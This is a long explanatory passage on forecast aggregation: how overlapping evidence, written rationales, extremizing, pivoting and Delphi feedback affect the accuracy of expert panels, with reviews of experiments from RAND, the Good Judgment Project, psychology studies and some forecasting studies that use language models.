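In the case where both experts read the newsletter and each has a private source, a reader might know that half of each expert's evidence is shared, but not how strong the newsletter's evidence was. The right answer would be 4 to 1 if both experts' confidence came entirely from the newsletter, and 16 to 1 if it came entirely from their private sources. Srinivasan and colleagues' formula for such a reader adds up the experts' log odds and divides by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the fraction of evidence that any two experts share. With ρ at 0.5, this gives odds of 6.3 to 1, or 86 percent.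 That is better than the average, but a reader who saw the reasons would get to 89 percent.

With more experts the gap can widen. Count the evidence held by one expert as 1. After t experts have given only numbers, the reader has the equivalent of t / (1 + (t − 1)ρ). With reasons, the second expert adds 1 − ρ, and each later expert adds the previous contribution multiplied by (1 − ρ)^α. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly new evidence runs out. When half of any two experts' evidence overlaps, the totals are:

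| Experts | Numbers only | With reasons, α = 1 | With reasons, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| Ceiling | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.71 |

If new evidence runs out quickly (α = 1), reasons bring the panel to the same ceiling with fewer experts. Five experts who explain themselves would match 31 who give only numbers. If new evidence runs out more slowly, reasons raise the ceiling, because the sum of ten experts' numbers counts evidence they all hold ten times and evidence held by only one of them once. A reader who has only the numbers can shrink the total but cannot correct those proportions.

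In this model, reasons add nothing when the experts share all their evidence or none of it, provided the reader knows which. Srinivasan and colleagues also assume that writing a rationale does not change the writer's forecast, and that a single rationale is useless without others to compare it with. A manager who already trusted an expert's 60 percent forecast would therefore gain nothing from the sentence about the union halls. The model covers only the benefit of sorting new evidence from old, and Srinivasan and colleagues have not yet tested it in an experiment.

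### Paying for reasons

In this model, writing takes effort and doesn't benefit the writer, so Srinivasan and colleagues designed a payment scheme. A principal who wants a forecast hires a supervisor, who reads the experts' reports and gives the principal an updated probability after each one. Once the outcome is known, the principal scores every probability by the logarithm of the chance it assigned to that outcome. The supervisor earns more the further each update improves on the starting probability. Each expert's pay depends on how much the supervisor's score changed after that expert's report.

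If the first expert's report moves the supervisor from 50 to 80 percent, the expert earns ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 units, if the dockers strike and loses 0.92 if they do not. The expected gain is 0.19 if 80 percent is right. A second expert who moves the supervisor from 80 to 89 percent can expect to gain only 0.03 if 89 percent is right. The principal therefore has to pay more per unit to experts who are likely to add less, or they will not have enough incentive to write.

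These payments alone would not lead experts to write down their reasons. Each expert has already read everything that came before, so a supervisor who trusts the expert will adopt the expert's probability with or without an explanation. Writing one takes effort and brings no extra pay. Without written reasons, later experts cannot separate new evidence from old, and the supervisor's later forecasts become less accurate.

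The supervisor can prevent this by promising in advance to ignore any probability that comes without reasons, so that an expert who sends only a number earns nothing. The promise has to be binding because a bare number still contains information, and the supervisor will be tempted to use it to improve their score. If experts expect the supervisor to do so, they will go back to sending bare numbers. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with a binding promise and enough pay, reporting honest numbers with honest reasons is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

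The scheme gives experts less incentive to be honest in their reasons than in their numbers, because an expert can invent a different rationale that supports the same probability and earn the same amount. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying each expert according to the supervisor's later scores, which would get worse if a false rationale misled later experts. Under the rule, the supervisor would also have to ignore experts who have good judgement but cannot put it into words, a drawback the model leaves out.

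Srinivasan and colleagues propose a variant for questions that nobody can settle soon. The process stops at a random point, and the principal's last probability is used in place of the outcome. Experts then earn money for moving the principal's probability towards its final value. This rewards accuracy only if later experts tend to correct misleading arguments, which Srinivasan and colleagues expect.

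### When exchanging numbers is enough

The best-known argument for numbers alone comes from Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that two rational people with the same prior must assign an event the same probability if each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) describes how two such people could reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities and updating each time. It cites a result by Scott Aaronson that limits how many rounds this takes. The limit does not depend on how far apart the two people start, but it quadruples if the allowed difference between their final probabilities is halved.

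Suppose each expert in the newsletter example knows that the other has read the newsletter and has one private source. The first announces odds of 4 to 1. The second divides by 2 for the newsletter, infers that the first expert's private source is worth 2, and multiplies their own odds by that to reach 8 to 1. The first can then do the same calculation in reverse. They agree on the right answer without giving any reasons, but only because the second expert already knew what the first expert's number was based on.

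Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the experts have pooled what they know. In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin in private, then estimate the probability that the two coins landed differently. Both say 50 percent, so they agree immediately and neither has reason to update. If they had told each other how their coins landed, they would have known whether the coins differed.

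Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this kind of false consensus cannot happen when the experts' private evidence is independent given the outcome. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, reach a similar conclusion for evidence that adds less the more an expert already knows. If experts with such evidence nearly agree, they are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing all of it.

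A second, separate report of angry dockers probably adds less than the first. But suppose one expert knows that the union will strike only if the employer refuses arbitration, and another knows that the employer has refused. Neither fact means much alone, but together they nearly settle the question. Reasons are most valuable for evidence like this. The proofs also depend on flawless reasoning and repeated exchanges, and a survey that asks each expert once and averages the answers includes no exchanges.

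### Repairing the average with a formula

An analyst who has only the experts' first answers can still correct for underconfidence by extremizing, or moving the average further from the prior. When the prior is 50%, a simple way to do this is to raise the average odds to a power. In the opening example, powers of 1, 1.5 and 2 turn odds of 4 to 1 into 4, 8 and 16 to 1, the correct answers for the three rows. Choosing the power is difficult. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) recommends plain averaging for forecasters who work closely together and a more extreme answer for those who study separate sources.

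The analyst also needs to know the prior. Suppose strikes follow one pay dispute in ten and two experts both say 30 percent. Each has found evidence for a strike, and if their evidence is independent, the combined probability should be 62 percent. An analyst who assumed an even prior and squared the odds would get 16 percent, moving the forecast in the wrong direction. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, show that moving the average away from the true prior gives a substantially better performance guarantee than is possible without knowing the prior. Their result also requires evidence with diminishing returns.

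An analyst could estimate a suitable power from many past questions answered by the same panel, but a single question provides no such record. According to *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018), when the panel is large, nobody can guarantee a good combination for a single question from the forecasts alone without knowing how the experts' evidence is related. Knowing that the experts all drew on one source, such as the same dataset, doesn't help much. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) shows that a common source is compatible with any pattern of correlation between their conclusions.

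Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, instead ask each person for a second number, a prediction of the average of everyone else's answers. Their method, called pivoting, uses this prediction to separate shared information from private information.

For example, a large panel might be estimating how often a coin lands heads, when the true rate is 60 percent. Every panellist sees the same ten flips, three of which are heads, plus ten private flips. Each answers with the share of heads among their 20 flips. The private flips average six heads per panellist, so the panel's average answer is 9 out of 20, or 45 percent. This is too low because the same unlucky flips affect every answer.

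When the panellists predict one another's answers, they know that the others saw the same three heads. For the others' private flips, they can only use their own estimates, which average 45 percent, or 4.5 heads in ten. The average prediction is therefore 7.5 heads in 20, or 37.5 percent. Minimal pivoting, the simplest version of the method, adds the 7.5-point gap between the average answer and the average prediction to the average answer, giving 52.5 percent. Adding twice the gap would give exactly 60 percent, but the analyst would need to know that half of each panellist's evidence was shared to choose that correction. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a stronger correction than the minimal one.

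Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* tested pivoting in three experiments, two of them on real-world forecasts, and concluded that the minimal version can significantly beat the plain average. In Palley and Soll's coin experiment, pivoting helped most when the coin was close to fair. The method assumes people have a good idea of what others know. If all the panellists think everybody else agrees with them, the gap is zero and pivoting leaves the average unchanged. It can also produce impossible answers for probabilities near the ends of the scale. For example, an average of 95 percent with an average prediction of 85 percent would give 105 percent.

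### The weight and the assumptions behind a number

Besides the overlap between experts, a single probability omits how much evidence lies behind it. If one expert has seen a coin land heads once in two flips and another has seen it land heads 70 times in 100 different flips, an analyst who averages their estimates gets 60 percent. Their combined record is 71 heads in 102 flips, or about 70 percent.

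The lost information can also matter to the person deciding. In spring 2011, US intelligence analysts and officials debated the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that President Obama found this discussion confusing, even misleading. John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* quotes Obama's later complaint that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

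Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single figure with no logical loss. This seems right for a decision that cannot wait. A manager who must book the ships this afternoon and accepts a 20 percent chance of a strike no longer needs the range. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that statements of confidence are most useful when they indicate how far the probability might move as new information arrives.

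Suppose two experts both say 20 percent. One relies on a long record of similar disputes and expects to learn nothing more before the ships sail. The other is waiting for the union's ballot on Friday, and sees a one in four chance that the result will raise the probability to 65 percent and a three in four chance that it will lower it to 5 percent, which averages to 20. The manager has a good reason to wait until Friday only in the second case. The second expert could have given these numbers, but a survey that asks for one probability would not record them. Asking for a "confidence level" may not help either, because analysts and decision makers often struggle to define the term (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*).

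A probability may also depend on an assumption that the expert never states. One expert may say 20 percent assuming that a government mediator will step in, while another says 20 percent expecting no mediator. If the government then announces that it will stay out, only the first forecast is out of date. A manager who knew the assumptions would ask the first expert for a new number. Averages in surveys about AI can also hide such differences.

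### Does real prose reveal the evidence?

Srinivasan and colleagues assume that a rationale reveals all of an expert's evidence. The short rationales typical in the geopolitical tournament have room for a newspaper story or a base rate, but not for everything an expert knows. Karvetski and colleagues found that the rationale and the forecast pointed the same way in nearly every case. A supervisor who ignored reports in which the two conflicted would therefore have discarded very few, but a rationale can match the forecast and still leave out most of the evidence.

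Ding and Pivato (2021), in *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, argue that people have to choose what to mention because nobody can pass on all their education and experience. In their model everyone is honest, but explaining takes effort, so people speak up only when they disagree with the majority, and mention only evidence for their own side. If they speak one at a time, the group can still reach the decision it would have made with all the evidence. This is guaranteed under certain conditions, including that no two members hold the same evidence and that at least one member's evidence is evenly balanced. If all the dissenters speak at once, their one-sided evidence can leave the group stuck on a worse answer. Tausczik and Boons, in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, also report that a large body of research finds shared-information bias in small groups, whose members tend to focus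 on what they all already know. The information that would add most to the average is then the least likely to come up.

Software can force a forecaster to list the evidence more carefully. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model calculates a base probability, lists the factors it has not yet counted, and merges any that share a cause. The model then gives each factor a likelihood ratio, and the system multiplies them. On 37 questions, the full system had a Brier score of 0.0764, compared with 0.0824 without the check for overlapping factors and 0.0815 when the model weighed the factors in prose instead of multiplying likelihood ratios. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but 37 questions are too few to be sure of differences this small.

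Even these structured reports left things out. News of a ceasefire involving Iran helped raise share prices broadly in April 2026. The model often mentioned the news in its search summaries, but counted it as a factor in only about half of its stock forecasts resolving on 22 April. A reader who saw the ceasefire in the text could not assume it had affected the forecast.

In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested the exchange of evidence more directly, on 250 questions from a prediction market. They gave three copies of a language model some shared documents and some that only one copy could see. When the copies exchanged arguments along with the documents they cited, the Brier score was 0.1647. When they exchanged only numbers, it was 0.1687, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This setup favoured written reasons more than a typical human panel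 would, because few human panellists attach their sources in full.

Li and colleagues also gave every copy all the documents from the start. The score was significantly worse, at 0.1815, when the copies exchanged both probabilities and arguments. It was 0.1649 when they exchanged only arguments. On these questions, seeing one another's probabilities seems to have hurt the score more than having no private evidence did. On a second set of questions, however, private evidence significantly improved the score.

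Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, also tried to measure the value of pooling evidence by giving different facts to different models. The facts did not measurably improve the forecasts even when one model had all of them, so there was little to gain from pooling them. Experiments with human panels are needed to test whether people gain from exchanging reasons.

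The theory also depends on readers noticing when two rationales rest on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites several experiments in which people treated overlapping sources as independent, a mistake known as correlation neglect. If both experts in the opening example had read only the newsletter, the right answer would be 80 percent. A reader who took their rationales for separate evidence would arrive at 94 percent, which is less accurate than the plain average.

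## Does writing down reasons make a forecaster more accurate?

Writing down reasons may change the number an expert gives, though the model of overlapping evidence assumes it does not. People who have to explain a forecast might notice a flaw in their argument or remember a fact that counts against it. They might also become more convinced of a view they had held only loosely. Psychologists have looked for both effects, mostly with quiz questions and predictions of basketball games.

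### Reasons for and against

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave paid volunteers quiz questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. On ten of the questions, people chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50 to 100 percent, that it was right. Before answering the next ten, they filled in a table with every reason they could think of for and against each answer, and rated how strong each reason was. This took about three minutes a question.

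Without the table, the 68 people in the analysis gave an average probability of 72 percent and were right 63 percent of the time. With it, they gave 70 percent and were right 67 percent of the time, so their overconfidence fell from nine percentage points to three. Their Brier score improved from 0.246, barely better than always saying 50 percent, to 0.209. Nearly half of that gain came from better calibration. People also chose the right answer more often and got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but either change could have been due to chance.

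Practice is unlikely to explain the improvement, even though everyone answered the plain questions first. In the second experiment, calibration did not improve from one set of ten questions to the next while the instructions stayed the same.

In that experiment, 200 new volunteers first answered 30 questions without writing reasons. On 30 more, they chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then gave a probability. One group wrote a reason supporting their answer, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. In the table below, calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities people stated and how often they were right, so lower is better.

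| What people wrote | Overconfidence, without and with reasons | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers (first experiment) | 9.1 and 2.8 points | 0.022 and 0.005 |
| One supporting reason | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| One contradicting reason | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

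Koriat and colleagues concluded that writing down reasons helps only when the reasons contradict the person's answer, because people think of supporting reasons anyway. Other data from the first experiment fit this explanation. People's confidence in an answer correlated at .66 with the strength of the first reason they gave for it, and at .00 with the strength of the first reason they gave for the other answer.

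The evidence that contradicting reasons help is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Calibration error fell by 0.006 both in the group that wrote only a contradicting reason and in the group that wrote one supporting and one contradicting reason, but only the first group's improvement was statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues then asked 44 more people to write a reason for each answer before choosing, and found no improvement. A single contradicting reason may therefore help a little or hardly at all. The long list in the first experiment clearly helped more.

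This matters for expert panels because asking experts to "please explain your forecast" encourages them to give supporting reasons. In the port example, the expert who said 10 percent because both sides were still negotiating had presumably thought of that reason before writing it down. Asking for the best reason to expect a strike might have improved that forecast more. Asking about alternatives other than the opposite outcome may also help. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) used three experiments to test the idea that considering any plausible alternative leads people to imagine several, which makes their judgement less biased.

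*Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983), a later paper co-written by two of the original researchers, says that few procedures had reduced overconfidence, and that those that had might simply have hinted to people how to change their answers. Someone asked to write down why they could be wrong may guess that the researcher wants a lower number. That would also explain why contradicting reasons lowered confidence in general, while the strength of those reasons on a particular question made no difference.

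A hint to be less confident helps overconfident people but harms others. Koriat's volunteers were overconfident by nine percentage points on the plain questions. Over three years of the geopolitical tournament, forecasters were overconfident by about three points, and those who had been trained and worked in teams were overconfident by one point. The tournament forecasters had much less to gain from a general push towards 50 percent.

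### When giving reasons makes judgement worse

The best-known evidence that analysing one's reasons can harm judgement comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). In one study, 49 students judged several brands of strawberry jam, and those who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters than those who did not. A second study compared 243 students' preferences for college courses with expert opinion. According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a summary of the jam study for students, introspection probably made people focus on features that were easy to notice but irrelevant.

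The jam study gives reason to suspect that explaining a judgement can distort it, but it can't show that forecasts get worse, because it measured preferences. Liking a jam that the experts dislike is not an error in the same sense as giving a 5 percent chance to a strike that then happens.

Halberstadt and Levine (1999), in *Effects of reasons analysis on the accuracy of predicting basketball games*, asked self-described basketball experts to predict games in a national college tournament. They told half to analyse and list their reasons before predicting, and the other half not to. The people who gave reasons picked fewer winners and predicted margins of victory less accurately.

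According to *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a book on predicting the same tournament, the people who listed three reasons for each game picked 65.2 percent of the winners. That compares with 70.4 percent for those who went with their gut and 78.1 percent for the betting market. Halberstadt and Levine suggested that reasoning brings to mind particular facts about the teams, which crowd out the base rate, in this case how well each team usually plays. If so, reasoning moves forecasters from the outside view to the inside view.

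Kelly's dissertation, *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, found that making detailed predictions made forecasts less accurate for some kinds of game but not others, depending on which information it led people to use. Kelly's forecasters added detail rather than giving reasons, so the result offers only indirect support for the proposed mechanism.

The basketball result is also fragile. Each year's round had only eight games, over which the two groups differed by less than half a game per person. Because everyone predicted the same games, a couple of upsets could have favoured whichever group happened to lean towards the weaker teams, even if more people had taken part.

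In the master's thesis *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts*, Langbehn (2023) tried to replicate the advantage of gut feeling in five experiments and found no sign of it. Langbehn concluded that the choice between gut feeling and reasoned analysis is unlikely to affect sports forecasts at all. Five null results outweigh one positive result from a handful of games, so reasoning probably does little or no harm to accuracy. Langbehn's results also give no reason to expect that writing down reasons will improve a forecast.

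### Why people who write rationales look better

The geopolitical tournament of 2011 to 2015 seems to offer far more data. Its organisers encouraged forecasters to write rationales but did not require them, so one could compare those who wrote with those who did not. Karvetski and colleagues report something close to this comparison. They standardised accuracy so that zero is the average of everyone who answered the same questions, with or without a rationale. Forecasters who wrote at least one rationale of ten words or more in a season averaged 0.06, and those who did so on at least ten questions averaged 0.13.

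The lead is small, and writing need not have caused any of it. Anyone who wrote ten rationales had also answered at least ten questions, while the average of zero included people who dropped in for one or two. Karvetski and colleagues themselves describe the figures as a modest association between accuracy and activity, by which they mean both forecasting and writing. Keen forecasters probably read more news and revise their numbers more often. In three seasons of the tournament, the number of forecasts a person made per question correlated with that person's accuracy at .52 on average. (The measure of accuracy also gave credit for answering more questions, which probably raises that figure.)

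Comparing each forecaster's own forecasts with and without written reasons would not solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster who follows Turkish politics writes three paragraphs about an election in Turkey but gives only a number for the price of gold. The Turkish forecast will probably be better, but because the forecaster knew more about the subject, not because they wrote about it.

In the same data, Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast that came with a rationale to the median of the previous eleven forecasts, each from a different person. 43 percent beat that median, and 48 percent did worse. This doesn't show that writing reasons hurts accuracy, because the median of eleven people is hard for any individual to beat, with or without a rationale.

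Selection can also affect the results when everybody writes. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, five groups of five people used the IDEA protocol to judge whether 25 findings from the social and behavioural sciences would hold up in a repeat study. All of them described their reasoning, and those who used a wider range of reasons were more accurate. Thinking of more reasons may have improved their judgement, or perhaps the people who knew more about research methods had more to write about and would have been just as accurate without writing.

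### Judging forecasters on their reasoning

An experiment in the tournament's last season avoided this problem by assigning people to groups at random. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the tournament, gave its forecasters 90 minutes of online training in good practice, such as looking for comparison classes. It then told one group that it would judge them only on accuracy, a second only on their reasoning process, and a third on both equally. About 1,850 people took part and could answer up to 137 questions over ten months.

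Half of the process score came from other forecasters' ratings of how useful a person's written reasons were and how well they applied the training. The other half came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating often and linking to sources.

The team averaged the forecasts in each group and scored the averages on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale.

| What the team judged | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
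|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and process equally | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |

The process group did significantly worse than the accuracy and mixed groups. The gap was smaller for individual forecasters, at about 0.02 between the process and accuracy groups, and on a second measure of accuracy this difference could have been due to chance. These two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season but differed more on later ones. Individuals in the mixed group did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone.

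One likely cause is feedback. The accuracy group received a Brier score whenever a question closed. The process group also learned the outcomes, but it received monthly marks for process during the season and its Brier scores only afterward. The marks may also have drawn effort away from accuracy, because they gave people a reason to seek high ratings from other forecasters, and those ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy.

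The experiment also shows that comparing forecasters who write down reasons with those who don't could be misleading. In all three groups, forecasters who said they used the training guidelines more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use the guidelines and followed them more diligently than the accuracy group, was the least accurate. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues add that forecasters reported their use of the guidelines by ticking boxes, and that such reports are an unreliable guide to how people reached a judgement.

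The experiment compared rewards, and people in every group could write rationales, so the results don't show how writing affects the writer. It suggests that an organiser who wants accurate numbers should score the numbers, and that also asking for good reasons does little harm to individual accuracy.

### An experiment that would settle it

To test this directly, researchers could wait until a forecaster had agreed to answer a question, then randomly require either a forecast with a rationale or a number alone. Each person would do both across questions, so differences between keen and casual forecasters would not bias the comparison. Random assignment would also stop people from saving their explanations for the subjects they knew best.

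The test would need more than two conditions. Koriat's results suggest separate versions for "explain your forecast" and "explain why you might be wrong". Three minutes of writing also gives forecasters time to think, so another group should spend the same time on a question without writing anything. The researchers would have to count how many people abandoned a question after learning that they had to write. If the less careful forecasters gave up, those who remained would look more accurate even if writing had not helped them.

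Testing whether written reasons improve accuracy would take many questions. Suppose that the events in question happen one time in five, that forecasters give an average probability of 30 percent without a rationale, and that writing one lowers the average to 25 percent. The expected Brier score improves by 0.0075. On any single question, though, the score improves by 0.0275 if the event does not happen and worsens by 0.0725 if it does, so the standard deviation of the change is 0.04. The researchers would need about 115 independent questions for the expected improvement to be twice its standard error, however many people answered each one.

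Halberstadt and Levine ran a simple test of whether writing down reasons improves accuracy, using basketball predictions. Langbehn's experiments revisited the question, with conflicting results. One season of the tournament would have been just about long enough to run such a test on geopolitical questions, but its rationales were optional, and its accountability experiment changed what forecasters earned credit for rather than whether they wrote rationales.

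## Does sharing reasons make a panel more accurate?

When panel members read one another's reasons and then answer a question again, their second forecast is often better than their first. The reasons may explain the improvement, but so may other parts of the process. Organisers usually share the group's median along with the reasons, and answering twice gives experts a chance to correct mistakes. Experts who discuss a question in a team may also try harder because their colleagues are watching. To separate these effects, a researcher needs to compare several panels that differ in one respect at a time.

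| Between the two answers, panellists | Compared with | The difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| receive nothing | their own first answers | a second attempt |
| see the group's median and range | a panel that received nothing | seeing the numbers |
| see the median, the range and the reasons | a panel that saw only the numbers | reading the reasons |
| discuss the question in a team | a panel that read the reasons | talking and belonging to a team |

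Most experiments make only one or two of these comparisons, and some compare only the panel's first answers with its last.

### Asking again and showing the median

Dalkey's RAND experiments with students show how much a panel can gain from a second round when the feedback is mostly numbers. Across eleven groups, the median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. No group had more losses than gains, but the improvement was much less dramatic than the narrowing of the range of answers.

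Panels can improve in this way without exchanging any reasons. The students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them, and most of those who changed moved towards the median. Suppose five people estimate how many days a strike will last, and the true answer is 6. Three say 5, 6 and 7 and keep their answers. The other two say 14 and 18, see that the median is 7, and come down to 10 and 12. The mean falls from 10 to 8, which is closer to the true answer, although nobody has learned anything about the strike. The median stays at 7 because nobody's estimate crosses it.

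The students' medians moved, usually towards the true answer, so convergence alone cannot explain the changes. Dalkey found that among students equally far from the median, those further from the true answer changed their answers more. He compared this to two forces acting on a panellist, a strong pull towards the median and a weaker one towards the truth. He could not explain the second pull from his data. Perhaps seeing that others disagreed led some students to remember something they had overlooked.

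The pull towards the median makes the panel less accurate when the outlier is the best-informed member. If the port expert drops from 60 percent to 20 because nobody else is near 60, the panel's mean falls from 21 to 13 percent. If the dockers then strike, the mean's Brier score is 0.76 instead of 0.62, where higher is worse.

Convergence also makes agreement a less reliable sign of accuracy. In the first round, groups whose answers lay close together tended to have smaller errors. In the second round, errors were typically larger than in the first for the same spread of answers, and Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much. When the first median was very accurate, the second was on average worse. This is partly unavoidable, because an answer that is nearly right has little room to improve. Dalkey suggested that organisers might skip the second round on such questions if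 they could identify them.

Panels can improve even without seeing the median. *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996) describes an experiment in which people forecast economic and political events under three Delphi-like procedures, one of which gave them no feedback. Accuracy rose under all three, apparently for different reasons. Researchers therefore cannot assume that feedback caused a panel's improvement between rounds.

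### Adding reasons to the numbers

One of the RAND experiments directly tested the effect of sharing reasons. Two groups answered 20 questions in three rounds and saw the medians and quartiles between rounds. In the second round, members of one group had to write reasons for any new answer outside the middle half of the first-round answers. The whole group read a summary of these reasons before the third round. The other group wrote reasons only in the third round, and nobody passed them on.

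The group that exchanged reasons improved no more than the comparison group. Dalkey considered this result unequivocal, but none of the changes in either group was statistically significant. Over the three rounds, the comparison group's median changed on only ten of the 20 questions and became more accurate on six of them. Even eight improvements out of ten changes could be due to chance, so the experiment could have detected only a very large benefit from sharing reasons.

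An earlier RAND experiment was also discouraging. Groups of five answered in four rounds and exchanged reasons along the way. Their answers were most accurate in the second round and less accurate after that. Without a comparison group, Dalkey could not tell whether exchanging reasons had caused the decline.

Sharing reasons was unlikely to help much on these questions. The students were estimating such things as the number of women marines at the end of the Second World War, and they had only their general knowledge because the researchers allowed no outside information. In the model of overlapping evidence, reasons add nothing when everyone already has the same evidence, and these students came close to that case. On a port panel where only one expert knows about the union halls, that expert's reasons would give the others new evidence.

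In a follow-up experiment, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970, *The Delphi Method, IV*) had two groups answer 20 general-knowledge questions and revise their answers after feedback. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles in the feedback made the answers significantly more accurate and led people to change more of them. This is the best evidence from the RAND experiments that the content of feedback matters. But the researchers chose the fact, so it was bound to be relevant and presumably true, whereas panellists' own reasons may be irrelevant or false.

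The same study tested Dalkey's suggestion of telling each person only where their answer ranked in the group, which would give them a motive to reconsider without showing them a median to move towards. This produced no improvement over showing the median and quartiles.

Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, compared two kinds of feedback in a real Delphi study. Experts rated a series of items in two rounds. Between rounds, some saw summary statistics and rationales, while others saw only rationales. The two groups changed their ratings by similar amounts. In one of the questionnaire's two sections, however, the change in agreement differed significantly between the groups, mainly because agreement fell among the experts who saw only rationales.

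If that result holds elsewhere, much of the convergence in Delphi studies comes from the statistics, and reasons on their own can reveal disagreements the panel had not noticed. Meijering and Tobi measured agreement and opinion change but not accuracy, so we cannot tell whether either group's ratings became more accurate. They also had no group that saw only statistics. More experts dropped out when they received both statistics and reasons, although in the third round the experts said they would prefer both.

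### Who changes their mind, and in which direction

A panel becomes more accurate only if people who are wrong change their minds more than people who are right. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) call a change that increases accuracy "virtuous" and argue that researchers should study what causes it in individuals. Their practical reason is that experiments on whole panels need many participants. For example, comparing panels of five with panels of nine would require about 60 panels of each size, or 840 participants, to have a good chance of detecting a moderate difference.

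Bolger and colleagues simulated a panel. They first asked 30 people to give reasoned answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks. Another 252 people, recruited online, then answered the same questions, giving a reason and a level of confidence. Each of them next saw between 6 and 18 of the earlier answers with their reasons, and could revise their own. Two thirds of the answers they saw always contradicted theirs. Some participants saw a single argument per side, reworded in each answer, while others saw three different arguments per side.

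Because the majority always disagreed with the participant, following it would have led people who were right into error. Suppose that 60 of 100 people first answer correctly and 40 incorrectly, and that a quarter of each group switch. Fifteen right answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become right, so the group ends up with five fewer right answers. The group would break even only if people who were wrong switched one and a half times as often as people who were right. Reasons could produce this difference if arguments for the right answer were usually more convincing than arguments for the wrong one.

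The number of answers people saw affected how often they changed their minds but not how much their accuracy improved. People changed their answers less often when the simulated group had ten members, including themselves, than when it was smaller or larger. People who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed their answers more often. People who were less confident at the start did not, which is unfortunate if low confidence signals a weak forecast. Overall, seeing three arguments on each side changed no more minds than seeing one argument reworded.

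The last result suggests that participants paid more attention to how many people disagreed with them than to the range of arguments. It doesn't show that the reasons had no influence, because every participant saw some. Adding a group that saw the same answers without reasons would have made it possible to measure that influence. Both the participants and the people whose reasons they read were members of the public, and the reasons probably contained little that a reader of the news did not already know.

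#### The burden of reading

A panellist in a group of 19 has 18 other people's reasons to read for every question. Belton, Wright and colleagues examined this burden in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, apparently in the same experiment. Participants rated their workload on a standard NASA scale from 0 to 100. The median rating was 53, about the same as for computer work in other studies, and it did not rise with group size. More than 80 percent rated their enjoyment above the middle of the scale.

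Belton and colleagues also found signs that people in the larger groups took shortcuts. When everyone on a side made the same argument, the average time to finish rose from 41 minutes in groups of 7 to 63 minutes in groups of 19. When the arguments varied, giving people more to think about, the average peaked at 58 minutes in groups of 13 and fell to 47 in groups of 19, perhaps because people in the larger groups started skimming. This is only a hint, because each condition had about 25 people, with very large differences between them. Belton and colleagues conclude that groups of up to 19 do not overload people, but warn that longer questionnaires or more complex reasons could do so in smaller groups.

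An organiser who wants more viewpoints on the panel therefore cannot assume that panellists will read every added page carefully. Merging reasons that make the same point would save reading time and stop a repeated argument from looking like several independent ones.

### Talking it over

The early experiments gave little support to the idea that face-to-face discussion makes a panel more accurate. In one, two groups of five graduate students at RAND answered half of 20 questions by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion answers on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

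A second experiment separated discussion from seeing the numbers. Twenty-three people answered 20 questions alone, saw the median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time.

| Change in the group's median | After seeing the numbers | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 8 questions | 9 questions |
| No change | 8 | 3 |
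| Less accurate | 4 | 8 |

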